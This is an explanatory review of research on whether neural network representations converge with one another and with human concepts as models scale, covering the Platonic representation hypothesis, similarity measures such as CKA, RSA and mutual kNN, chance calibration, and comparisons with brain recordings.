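# Whether neural representations converge on or diverge from human concepts as models scale

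## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, determines how it produces those numbers. When two inputs have similar lists, the rest of the computation treats them as alike. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science want to know whether networks with different designs and training data treat the same things as alike, whether people do too, and whether the agreement grows as networks become larger and better at their tasks.

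A narrow form of the question dates from 2015, when *Convergent Learning*, by Li, Yosinski and colleagues, asked whether networks of the same design that differ only in their random starting values learn largely the same features or different features that work equally well. The broad form dates from 2024, when four researchers at MIT proposed that networks of all kinds are converging on one shared model of reality. Researchers were still arguing about that proposal in late 2026.

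### Three photographs

Most people shown photographs of a lizard, a leafy plant and a dog would presumably pick the plant as the odd one out, since the other two are animals. A network like the image classifier ViT-B may well pick the dog instead. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that ViT-B's internal representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits, because the pictures shared texture, colour or background.

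A researcher can put the question to a network without words by feeding in each photograph, reading off the numbers and computing a similarity for each of the three pairs. The odd one out is the photograph outside the most similar pair. The invented example below uses two tiny networks, one that produces two numbers per photograph and one that produces three.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
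|---|---|---|
| Lizard | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Plant | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

Multiplying two photographs' numbers position by position and adding the products gives their similarity. In network A, the lizard and the plant score 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, the plant and the dog score 0.6, and the lizard and the dog score 0. Network B gives the same three scores. So both networks pair the lizard with the plant, unlike the person.

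A list such as (0.8, 0.6) is a *representation* of the photograph, also called a "vector" or "embedding". Its numbers are the coordinates of a point in an *embedding space*, which has one axis for each number. In real networks, this space often has hundreds or thousands of axes. Networks compute in stages, called *layers*, each of which takes the numbers from the previous stage and produces new ones. Each layer therefore has its own representation of the same input, and researchers have to choose which layer to study. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks at the second-to-last layer in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. A *modality* is a kind of data, such as images, text or sound.

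Comparing the two columns of the table number by number would be pointless, because nothing in training ties a position to a particular meaning. The lizard's first number is 1 in one network and 0 in the other, and network B has a third position with no counterpart in A. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that even two networks that are identical except for the order of their units do not fit together if half of one is plugged directly into the other. The similarities can be compared because both networks received the same photographs, so the tables of similarities line up entry by entry, however many axes each space has. Rotating all of A's points about the origin would change their numbers but not the similarities between them.

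The person in the example has no list of numbers, but researchers can build a table of similarities for people from a few thousand odd-one-out choices. Psychologists have compared systems in this way since 1970, under the name *second-order isomorphism*, which means a match between two sets of relations, whether or not the things related are themselves alike. The method also works across modalities if each image has a caption, because researchers can then compare the similarity between two images with the similarity between their captions. Researchers can instead fit a translation from one system's numbers to the other's and score how well it works, which is common practice with brain recordings. That also requires a common set of inputs. Reducing two tables to one score is harder than it looks, and some of the disputes depend on how researchers do it.

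Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. This sense of "alignment" is unrelated to whether an AI system has the values its makers want. Philosophers usually use "representation" to mean a state that stands for something and can get that thing wrong, so a list of numbers does not automatically qualify. If a pattern of numbers appears for both lizards and green plants, it could stand for lizards and be wrong about the plants, or stand for lizards-or-green-plants and be right in both cases. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding between these readings the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it against people who too quickly infer shared knowledge of the world from matching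 vectors.

### What counts as a human concept

In these comparisons, a human concept is a grouping, such as "animal", or a dimension, such as size, that people use and that shows in their judgements. The definition is behavioural, so it excludes a pattern in someone's brain that never affects a judgement and a dictionary entry that nobody sorts things by.

The largest body of evidence comes from THINGS, a collection of images covering 1,854 kinds of object. In the project's odd-one-out task, 12,340 online participants made 4.7 million choices (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*). An algorithm used these choices to build a space in which objects that people judged alike are close together, with dimensions simple enough for people to interpret. People do not always agree, and Muttenthaler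 and colleagues estimate that the best possible score for predicting their choices is about 67%. A human concept in this sense is therefore a regularity across many people that not every individual applies every time.

Human concepts also come in levels, from a breed of dog up to dogs, animals and living things. The lizard and the dog belong together only at the coarser levels. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that image networks capture these broad relations much less systematically than they capture similarities between close relatives, such as two breeds of dog.

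Testing a network against such judgements assumes that nearness in its embedding space corresponds to similarity as people judge it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) lists choices that can each change the answer, including the layer, how text is split into units, and whether "dog" is represented by the vector for the word or by an average over many examples. Companies that sell access to their models often do not let outsiders see the vectors. Studdiford and colleagues avoided the problem by giving language models a test much like the human one. They collected 35,000 similarity choices from each of 77 models and built a space from the answers.

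### Agreement with whom?

Discussions of convergence often conflate three questions: whether models become more like each other, whether they become more like human brains, as measured by recordings of brain activity, and whether they become more like human concepts, as measured by people's judgements. Networks A and B above agree perfectly with each other but not with the person, so convergence among models does not by itself show convergence with people.

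*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports something close to this in real networks. It tested whether sixteen image classifiers and a group of human observers made mistakes on the same pictures, using line drawings, black silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Some agreement arises by chance. On the silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%, so a person and a network with unrelated errors would still be both right or both wrong on 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46, or 52%, of the pictures. *Error consistency* measures only agreement beyond that level, so 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three.

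This evidence concerns errors rather than vectors, and the networks had all trained on the same collection of photographs, which may be why they made similar errors. The networks are also old. *LAION-C* (2025) reports model–human consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 on a newer set of distorted images, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) still found people more consistent with each other than with almost any model. The best commercial systems have since reached human levels of consistency on at least one task. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave silhouettes to 45 models, and 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those 34 were as consistent with people as people are with each other, and all four were closed commercial models.

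Models can score as similar without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how well two whole tables of similarities match, from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612 with each other, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. The authors attribute this to the models' shared architecture, meaning their common arrangement of layers and connections. Part of the similarity may instead be an artefact of the measure. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the computer scientist Maria Brbić asks why a measure should report any similarity between two random, untrained models. On either explanation, a high score between models need not reflect the world, let alone human concepts.

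Agreement among models is still relevant to agreement with people. Mahner and colleagues split each network's similarities into fifty dimensions and checked which ones recurred across the other networks. The half that recurred most predicted human odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the dimensions models share match human judgments better than the rest do, at least for photographs of everyday objects.

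A model can also come to match human judgements more closely without matching brain activity more closely. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf report that as networks grew and were trained on more data, their object recognition behaviour kept getting closer to that of humans, but their match to recordings from the visual system stopped improving.

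### Scale is not capability

*Scale* is a model's number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. *Capability* is measured performance on tasks. The two usually rise together, but they are distinct, since a better training method can raise capability at the same scale.

The distinction between size and capability affects the results. Among the 77 language models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, which ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, size had little influence on how closely a model matched human similarity judgements, but fine-tuning to follow instructions mattered a good deal. Scores on standard benchmarks tracked the human match to varying degrees, and none fully accounted for it, so capability was not a stand-in for human-likeness either. Developers do not usually publish the sizes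 of closed models, so for the strongest systems outsiders can often plot results only against capability.

### From Anna Karenina to Plato

Bansal and colleagues gave the name "Anna Karenina" to the possibility that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The name comes from the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. They used "snowflakes" for the opposite extreme, in which networks perform equally well but have completely incompatible internal representations.

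If the Anna Karenina scenario holds, one should be able to join the early layers of one good network to the later layers of another, through a simple connecting layer, without losing much performance. A weaker network should also improve when its early layers are replaced with those of a better network, such as a larger one or one trained on more data. Bansal and colleagues found evidence for both predictions, mostly in image classifiers that shared an architecture. The scenario doesn't specify what the common representation is. All good networks could be alike because they all exploit the same quirk of photographs on the internet.

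*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" in how they represent their inputs, even when they differ in training objective, data and modality. The paper describes a world of events, Z, of which images, X, and text, Y, are two projections, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave. "Reality" means the joint distribution over those events, that is, how probable their various combinations are. A network is trained only on projections, but more data and more tasks force it to capture more about Z, so networks that began from different projections should approach the same representation. The hypothesis thus combines the Anna Karenina scenario with a claim about what networks converge to. Evidence that networks agree supports the scenario much more directly than it supports that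 claim.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their hypothesis. A picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may never convey a total solar eclipse, so systems with different information cannot converge completely. A system built for one narrow job may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, so some of the convergence towards people may reflect what they choose to build, and other kinds of intelligence may be possible.

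The main challenge so far concerns how much agreement there is to explain. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual similarity scores for chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), scores that compare whole spaces then largely stopped rising with model size, but scores that compare only which items are near neighbours still rose. In two networks, the plant might be the lizard's nearest neighbour even though one gives the pair a similarity of 0.8 and the other 0.3. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim, convergence on neighbours alone, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. That claim may be too weak, since Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction itself can remove the trend in whole-space scores, and that convergence of whole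 spaces remains an open question.

### Three possible curves

Imagine a graph with capability along the bottom and some kind of agreement up the side. Researchers have reported or predicted three shapes.

Agreement between representations may rise steadily and still be low. Huh and colleagues measured how closely a language model's nearest neighbours among captions matched an image network's nearest neighbours among the corresponding pictures. The match improved roughly linearly as language models got better at predicting text, but the best scores reached only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference.

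It may level off. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested more than 600 image networks against eight sets of recordings from human and monkey brains. They fitted the formula

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is the match to the brain, X is training data, parameters or computation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As X grows, the subtracted term shrinks towards nothing and S approaches the plateau E. The match flattened on all three measures of scale, earliest for parameters. With A and α positive, a curve of this form can flatten but never turn down, so the fit alone is poor evidence against a later fall. Nor is E purely a property of the networks: using more brain recordings to fit the translation from network to brain raised the scores substantially.

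Agreement may instead rise and then fall. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, with how well they matched neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of its visual system. The match improved up to about 70% accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then declined. This is in tension with the plateau in Gokce and colleagues' work, but the two graphs aren't directly comparable because Gokce and colleagues' horizontal axis measures training resources rather than test accuracy.

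The idea of a rise and fall is older than that measurement. A 2019 forum post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes a conjecture by Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of networks. Olah thought that weak networks have muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for good ones. Stronger networks would have crisper concepts that people can recognise, up to about human performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien. Olah confirmed the account in the comments and explained that he expected abstractions that are extremely useful but take people more and more effort to understand. The evidence at the time was thin, mainly that better image classifiers seemed easier to interpret than worse ones.

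Olah's curve is about what people can understand, and it allows for models to keep becoming more like each other after they stop becoming more like us. For example, two Go programs far stronger than any human could converge on a way of grouping positions that no human player has ever used.

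## How similarity between representations is measured

Plotting any of these curves requires a single number for how similar two representations are. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams of the Flatiron Institute mentions a review that found well over thirty similarity measures in use. These measures differ mainly in which changes to a representation do not affect the score.

### What should count as the same

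When two networks process the same n inputs, the first network's vectors form a table X, and the second's form a table Y. Each table has a row for each input and a column for each number in the vector. The rows of X and Y correspond to the same inputs, but the tables may have different numbers of columns.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, classify similarity measures by which changes to a table of activations leave the score unchanged. The mildest changes are reordering the columns and rotating all the points together. Uniform scaling multiplies every number by the same constant. An invertible linear map is much more drastic because it can stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another, as long as it doesn't flatten any direction completely.

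There is a case for disregarding stretching too, because the next layer of a network usually starts with a linear map of its own, which could undo the stretching and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues also report two objections. The first is that stretching a representation can affect training. The second is that when a representation has at least as many columns as there are inputs, a linear map can carry almost any set of points onto any other, so a measure that disregards all such maps would rate nearly all representations as identical.

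### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each column's average, which gives the centred tables Xc and Yc. The linear version, which nearly everyone uses, is

CKA = ‖XcᵀYc‖² / (‖XcᵀXc‖ · ‖YcᵀYc‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The product XcᵀYc shows how strongly each column of X rises and falls with each column of Y. Multiplying the two networks' tables of pairwise similarities entry by entry and adding up gives the same numerator, so CKA is also a comparison of all pairwise similarities at once.

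Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, researchers compute a dissimilarity for every one of the n(n−1)/2 pairs of inputs, and then correlate the two lists:

RSA = corr(D_X, D_Y)

Researchers who compare two representations by correlating their lists of pairwise dissimilarities have to choose a measure of dissimilarity and a type of correlation. A common dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two vectors, and a common way to compare the lists is rank correlation, which uses only the order of the dissimilarities. Rotating the points leaves the ordinary distance between them unchanged but can change the correlation between two vectors, because computing that correlation involves subtracting the average of each vector's own numbers, which depends on the direction of the axes.

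Williams points out that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that stretching one axis or duplicating a feature changes both scores, although the vectors still carry the same information. This is a problem for brain recordings, where electrodes may pick up many neurons of one kind and few of another.

### Fitting one representation to the other

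Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for another pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower table runs out of directions. The usual score is the average of these correlations:

CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_d) / d

CCA's weights can undo any invertible linear map, so no such map affects the score. But directions containing mostly noise count as much as the main ones. The variant SVCCA first drops the directions that carry the last 1% or so of the variance. Another variant, PWCCA, gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original representation. *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics* (2025) shows that CCA and CKA each equal the average agreement between the best linear readouts from the two representations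 over many possible tasks, and differ only in how they restrain the readouts' weights.

Procrustes distance allows much less freedom. It is the gap that remains after the best rotation or reflection Q:

Procrustes = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

A distance of zero means a perfect match. Researchers usually centre both tables and scale them to the same overall size first, since differences in position or size would otherwise count. Unlike most of the alternatives, this measure is a true distance, so two networks that are both very close to a third must also be close to each other.

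Linear predictivity, the usual score for an encoding model of the brain, allows any linear map W from X to Y and measures how much of the variation in Y the map reproduces:

R² = 1 − ‖Yc − XcW‖² / ‖Yc‖²

Researchers fit W on some inputs, usually with a penalty on large weights, and calculate the score on others. The measure is asymmetric. A network might predict a brain region well because it contains everything the region does and much else, but the region would then predict the network badly. In Williams's terms, a high score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, whereas a high CKA or RSA means that the two organise information in the same way. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose restricting W to the strictest class of maps that still accurately predicts one animal's responses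 from another's.

Model stitching, the test that Bansal and colleagues used for the Anna Karenina scenario, involves no comparison of vectors at all. Only the connector s between network A's early layers and network B's later layers learns, and the score is the extra error:

penalty = min over s of error(B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early) − error(B)

A low penalty means that B's later layers can use the output of A's early layers. The two spaces may still be quite different, because the connector can compensate for the difference.

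### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mutual kNN) uses even less of the geometry. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in each space, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and take the share that the two sets have in common:

mutual kNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

In an example with k = 1, two hypothetical networks, P and Q, each represent a photograph as a single number, so each representation space is a line.

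| Photograph | P | Q | Nearest in P | Nearest in Q | Q after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 0 | 0 | snake | snake | 0 |
| Snake | 1 | 1 | lizard | lizard | 1 |
| Fern | 4 | 3 | oak | snake | 3 |
| Oak | 5 | 6 | fern | fern | 6 |
| Dog | 9 | 12 | wolf | wolf | −6 |
| Wolf | 11 | 14 | dog | dog | −4 |

The networks give the same nearest neighbour for every photograph except the fern, so mutual kNN is 5/6, or 0.83. CKA first subtracts the averages, 5 for P and 6 for Q. Because P and Q have only one column each, the formula then reduces to a squared correlation, 125² / (94 × 170), or 0.98.

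In the last column, the dog and the wolf are moved 18 places to the left in Q. They are still each other's nearest neighbours, and no other item's nearest neighbour changes, so mutual kNN stays at 0.83. CKA drops to 55² / (94 × 98), or 0.33, because the large distances that dominate it have changed. Studies of real networks typically use ten neighbours and measure nearness by the angle between vectors, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adds variants that also require the distances to agree.

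The next table shows which changes leave each score as it was.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| RSA with ordinary distance and rank correlation | yes | yes | no |
| RSA with correlation between vectors | no | yes | no |
| CCA (average) | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | only after normalising | no |
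| Mutual kNN | yes | yes | no |
| Linear predictivity, no penalty on weights | yes | yes | only if applied to X |
| Stitching with a linear connector | yes | yes | yes |

### Why wider networks look more alike

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated representations would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, shows that this baseline depends heavily on the measure.

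If X and Y are independent, the expected mutual kNN score is k/(n−1), however many columns the tables have. This is because an input's k neighbours in Y are a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs, so each of its neighbours in X has a k/(n−1) chance of being among them. The expected score is 0.2 for the six photographs and about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

For CKA the number of columns is crucial. Let X and Y each have d columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between a column of X and a column of Y is zero, but over n inputs the measured value misses zero slightly, and its expected square is about 1/n. There are d² pairs of columns, so the numerator, in units of covariance, comes to about d²/n. The denominator compares each table with itself. Each column matches itself, which contributes about d, and chance overlaps add d(d+1)/n,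 for a total of d(n+d+1)/n. Dividing gives

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d + 1)

Two tables of pure noise score about 0.5 when each has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives the general formula for tables of unequal width. The comparisons of image and language models that Gröger and colleagues reran had 0.19 to 8 columns per input. At those ratios, two equally wide tables of noise would score from about 0.16 to 0.89.

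In a random space with very many dimensions, nearly all points lie at right angles to one another. Each network's table of similarities between inputs then has large entries on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones everywhere else. The matching diagonals raise the CKA score even if the networks have nothing else in common. The score is also inflated when the representations really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs and any true CKA below 1, adding dimensions to two noisy representations drives the measured value towards 1. Debiased CKA, an established correction, removes the diagonal's contribution.

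Ordinary CKA is especially likely to overstate similarity to brain recordings, because experiments can show people only a limited number of pictures while scanners record from many locations. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans of people viewing 720 pictures and with magnetic recordings of people viewing 1,854. Ordinary CKA showed a substantial match with both. When they shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different picture, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for the scans and not at all for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data, slightly positive for the correctly paired scans, and zero for the correctly paired magnetic recordings.

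Procrustes scores also rise with width, but RSA scores stay near zero for unrelated data. Average CCA peaks when the number of columns is about equal to the number of inputs and then declines, while SVCCA hardly changes with width.

### Why deeper networks look more alike

Researchers rarely know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they commonly score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs. If each unrelated pair has a 5% chance of scoring above some value, and the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 99.9% (1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴). In practice, neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the pairs are not all independent, but adding layers still raises the highest score expected by chance.

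Gröger and colleagues put a ceiling on the expected best score by chance,

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ bounds its spread, M is the number of layer pairs and C is a constant. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Going from two layers per network to 128 raises M from 4 to 16,384 but √(log M) only from about 1.2 to 3.1. Still, larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects push in the direction that a study of scale is looking for.

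### Null calibration

The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose is to measure what chance produces in each particular comparison, using the networks' own vectors:

1. Score every layer of one network against every layer of the other, and keep the highest value, T.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in the second network only, so that the lizard in one table might sit opposite the oak in the other. Use the same shuffled order for all of that network's layers.
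3. Recompute every layer score and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat the shuffling and rescoring K times, each time with a new order. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 rounds.
5. Sort the K shuffled results together with T, and read off the value τ at the 95% mark. With 200 rounds, that is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Rescale, so that anything up to τ becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

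calibrated score = max((T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between inputs and preserves each network's width, depth and internal geometry. Calibration can reverse a ranking. Suppose a narrow pair of networks has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while a wide pair has a raw CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65. After calibration, the narrow pair scores higher, at 0.20 compared with 0.14 for the wide pair. Calibration usually changes mutual kNN scores very little because their thresholds are close to zero.

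Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic data where they knew the right answer. They generated unrelated tables of random numbers with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 columns, using both the normal distribution and distributions with more extreme values. Raw scores drifted upward for most measures, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The procedure falsely detected similarity at most 5% of the time, as it should with a 95% threshold. When they added a common signal to both tables, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. For CKA, the results closely matched those of the debiased formula, but shuffling also works for measures that have no such formula.

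In simulated networks of 2 to 128 unrelated layers, the best raw CKA score rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated best score did not. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best was not enough, because picking the highest score inflates the result. In real image networks, with the number of pictures fixed at 1,024, the threshold rose with the networks' combined width (a correlation of 0.88), so using the same correction for every model would have been wrong.

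The guarantee depends on the inputs being exchangeable, meaning that all pairings of them would be equally likely if there were no real relationship. Frames from the same few videos aren't exchangeable, because frames within a video resemble each other regardless of which network processes them. Researchers then have to restrict the shuffling, for example by swapping frames only within a video.

Calibration also does not provide a true scale of similarity. A calibrated score of 0.4 does not mean twice as much similarity as 0.2 in any agreed sense, and a calibrated CKA of 0.2 cannot be compared with a mutual kNN of 0.2. A result above the threshold can still be weak. All 204 pairs of image and language models that Gröger and colleagues examined beat chance, on both whole-space measures and neighbour scores.

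Shuffling also cannot show when similarity comes from a poor choice of pictures. If every animal in a collection stands on grass and every vehicle on tarmac, a network that sorts by background will produce much the same table as a person who sorts by object. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows in simulations that such confounds can produce high RSA scores between systems that classify objects in entirely different ways. Calibration would not remove this match because it is well above chance.

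### Which network looks most like a brain?

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used two measures, RSA and linear predictivity, to compare 47 image and video networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second clips. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models scored highest on both measures, but in most brain regions several very different networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The choice of measure affected whether brain alignment appeared to have reached its ceiling. By linear predictivity, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region. RSA showed no such saturation.

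Different similarity measures only partly agree on how to rank models. *Contravariance Theory* cites correlations across a collection of models of 0.73 between linear predictivity and RSA, 0.67 between linear predictivity and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. Some studies find closer agreement. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), CKA and RSA agreed closely on which brain areas match models (a correlation of 0.91). *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) suggests one reason agreement can be overstated. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked 27 audio representations similarly, but largely because all three separated trained models from simple controls. Without the controls, the rankings differed substantially. This matters for researchers asking whether the newest models are more brain-like than last year's, because they are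 comparing only trained models.

One way to choose a similarity measure is to test how well it tracks networks' behaviour. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found that CKA and Procrustes distance agreed best with behavioural measures, while linear predictivity, which neuroscientists favour, agreed only moderately. This is evidence against using linear predictivity to judge whether two systems work alike, but not against using it to predict brain activity.

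Measures disagree more when they use different data as well as different formulas. Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks image networks using tests of how well they match brain recordings and human and monkey behaviour. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared 80 networks that had complete results on 69 of these tests and found an average correlation between tests of 0.198. The two networks with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the brain recordings alone. They led because the overall score was a plain average and behavioural scores varied more than neural ones. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged ranks instead of scores, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.47.

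The choice of measure can even change the direction of a trend. Brain-Score results had risen with ImageNet accuracy before levelling off. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared only the parts of representations that help tell categories apart. For each pair of categories, such as boats and planes, they found the direction that best separates the two, recorded each picture's position along it, and correlated those positions between a network and a monkey's visual neurons. The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys, but averaged 0.29 between 43 networks and the monkeys, and it was lower for more accurate networks (a correlation of −0.70 with accuracy). The earlier Brain-Score trend came from different networks and recordings, so the change of measure may not explain the whole reversal.

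Comparisons between models have the same problem, and calibration does not remove it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared how 14 models (91 pairs) internally arrange 75 behaviours. After calibration, RSA and mutual kNN rose with the capability of the pair (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.40), but CKA did not (−0.38). RSA and CKA both compare whole tables, so these results do not fit a simple rule that models converge only in which items are neighbours.

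## Theoretical arguments that capable models should agree

If the choice of measure can reverse a trend, past scores don't reliably predict what larger models will do. Several researchers have instead used how networks train to argue about whether capable ones should learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards similarity: more tasks, larger models and a preference for simple solutions. They also derive the representation that networks would share in an idealised world.

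### More tasks leave fewer solutions

A network that only has to tell day from night can do it in many ways, such as by measuring average brightness. If it must also name animals and judge distances, most of those ways fail. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They treat each training example as a further constraint, so more data should have the same effect as more tasks. In earlier work comparing networks with brains, Cao and Yamins called the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions the *contravariance principle*.

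A set of solutions can shrink and still have very different members, so the argument has to assume that the surviving solutions resemble each other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies the simplest case, a two-layer linear network. Its hidden representation of an input x is W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden representation but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. Braun and colleagues found weights that perfectly solved a task about items in a hierarchy while the hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant. Adding tasks to such a network helps determine only the product W₂W₁, so Q remains arbitrary however many tasks are added.

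Robustness to noise in the weights restricts this freedom, because large hidden values and large output weights both amplify that noise. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't remove it.

Real networks have a nonlinear step between layers, often one that sets negative numbers to zero. Mixing the hidden numbers before that step changes which of them become zero, so Q no longer cancels. *Contravariance Theory* uses this to prove a formal version of the principle. It defines a task's difficulty at a given layer as m, the smallest number of nonlinear units a network of that design needs there to do the task. If two networks' representations match up to a linear map at both that layer and the next, at least a fraction m/d of the first network's d units in that layer must each match a single unit in the other network. For a task that needs 90 nonlinear units, this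 guarantees that at least 90% of the units match in a layer of 100, but only 9% in a layer of 1,000. The guarantee therefore gets weaker if the layer gets wider and the task doesn't get harder.

Another theorem covers networks without redundant units. If two such networks agree at the last layer, they also agree at the earlier layers, except at rare settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi, who proved the theorem, leave open whether brains and trained networks lack redundant units and whether training avoids the exceptional settings. The first assumption looks doubtful for today's large models, which usually have far more parameters than their training data can determine.

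### Larger models and simpler solutions

The capacity hypothesis assumes that each training objective has a best representation. Two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations. Two larger networks can express more, so they should get closer to the optimum and therefore to each other. This argument requires a single optimum, or at least a family of similar ones, but the linear networks above have infinitely many that differ. For networks with different objectives to converge, their optima must also be nearly the same, which is hard to take for granted when one is trained to name dog breeds and another to fill in missing pixels.

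A larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which by itself would lead to more varied representations. Huh and colleagues therefore propose that training favours simple fits, and more strongly in bigger networks. This preference comes partly from deliberate penalties such as *weight decay*, which discourages large weights, and partly from the training process itself.

However, "simple" can mean several things. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, keeping the hidden values and output weights as small as possible allows only one table of similarities, which reflects the task. Keeping all the weights small also allows only one table, but it mixes the structure of the task with the statistics of the inputs. Two networks that receive the same events in different forms could each be as simple as possible in this second sense and still disagree.

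Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show exactly this for deep linear networks. Their main theorem, which first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), is nevertheless a striking case of agreement. Two networks of different depth and width train on different versions of the same data, where each version is an invertible linear transformation of the other. Almost none of the solutions with the lowest error have matching representations. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights after each small random batch of examples, acts as if it were minimising

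average error + η × (average squared gradient)

where the gradient measures how strongly a single example pushes on the weights, and η is the size of the training steps. In the limit of small steps, this extra term selects solutions in which every layer of one network has the same similarities as every layer of the other, up to scale.

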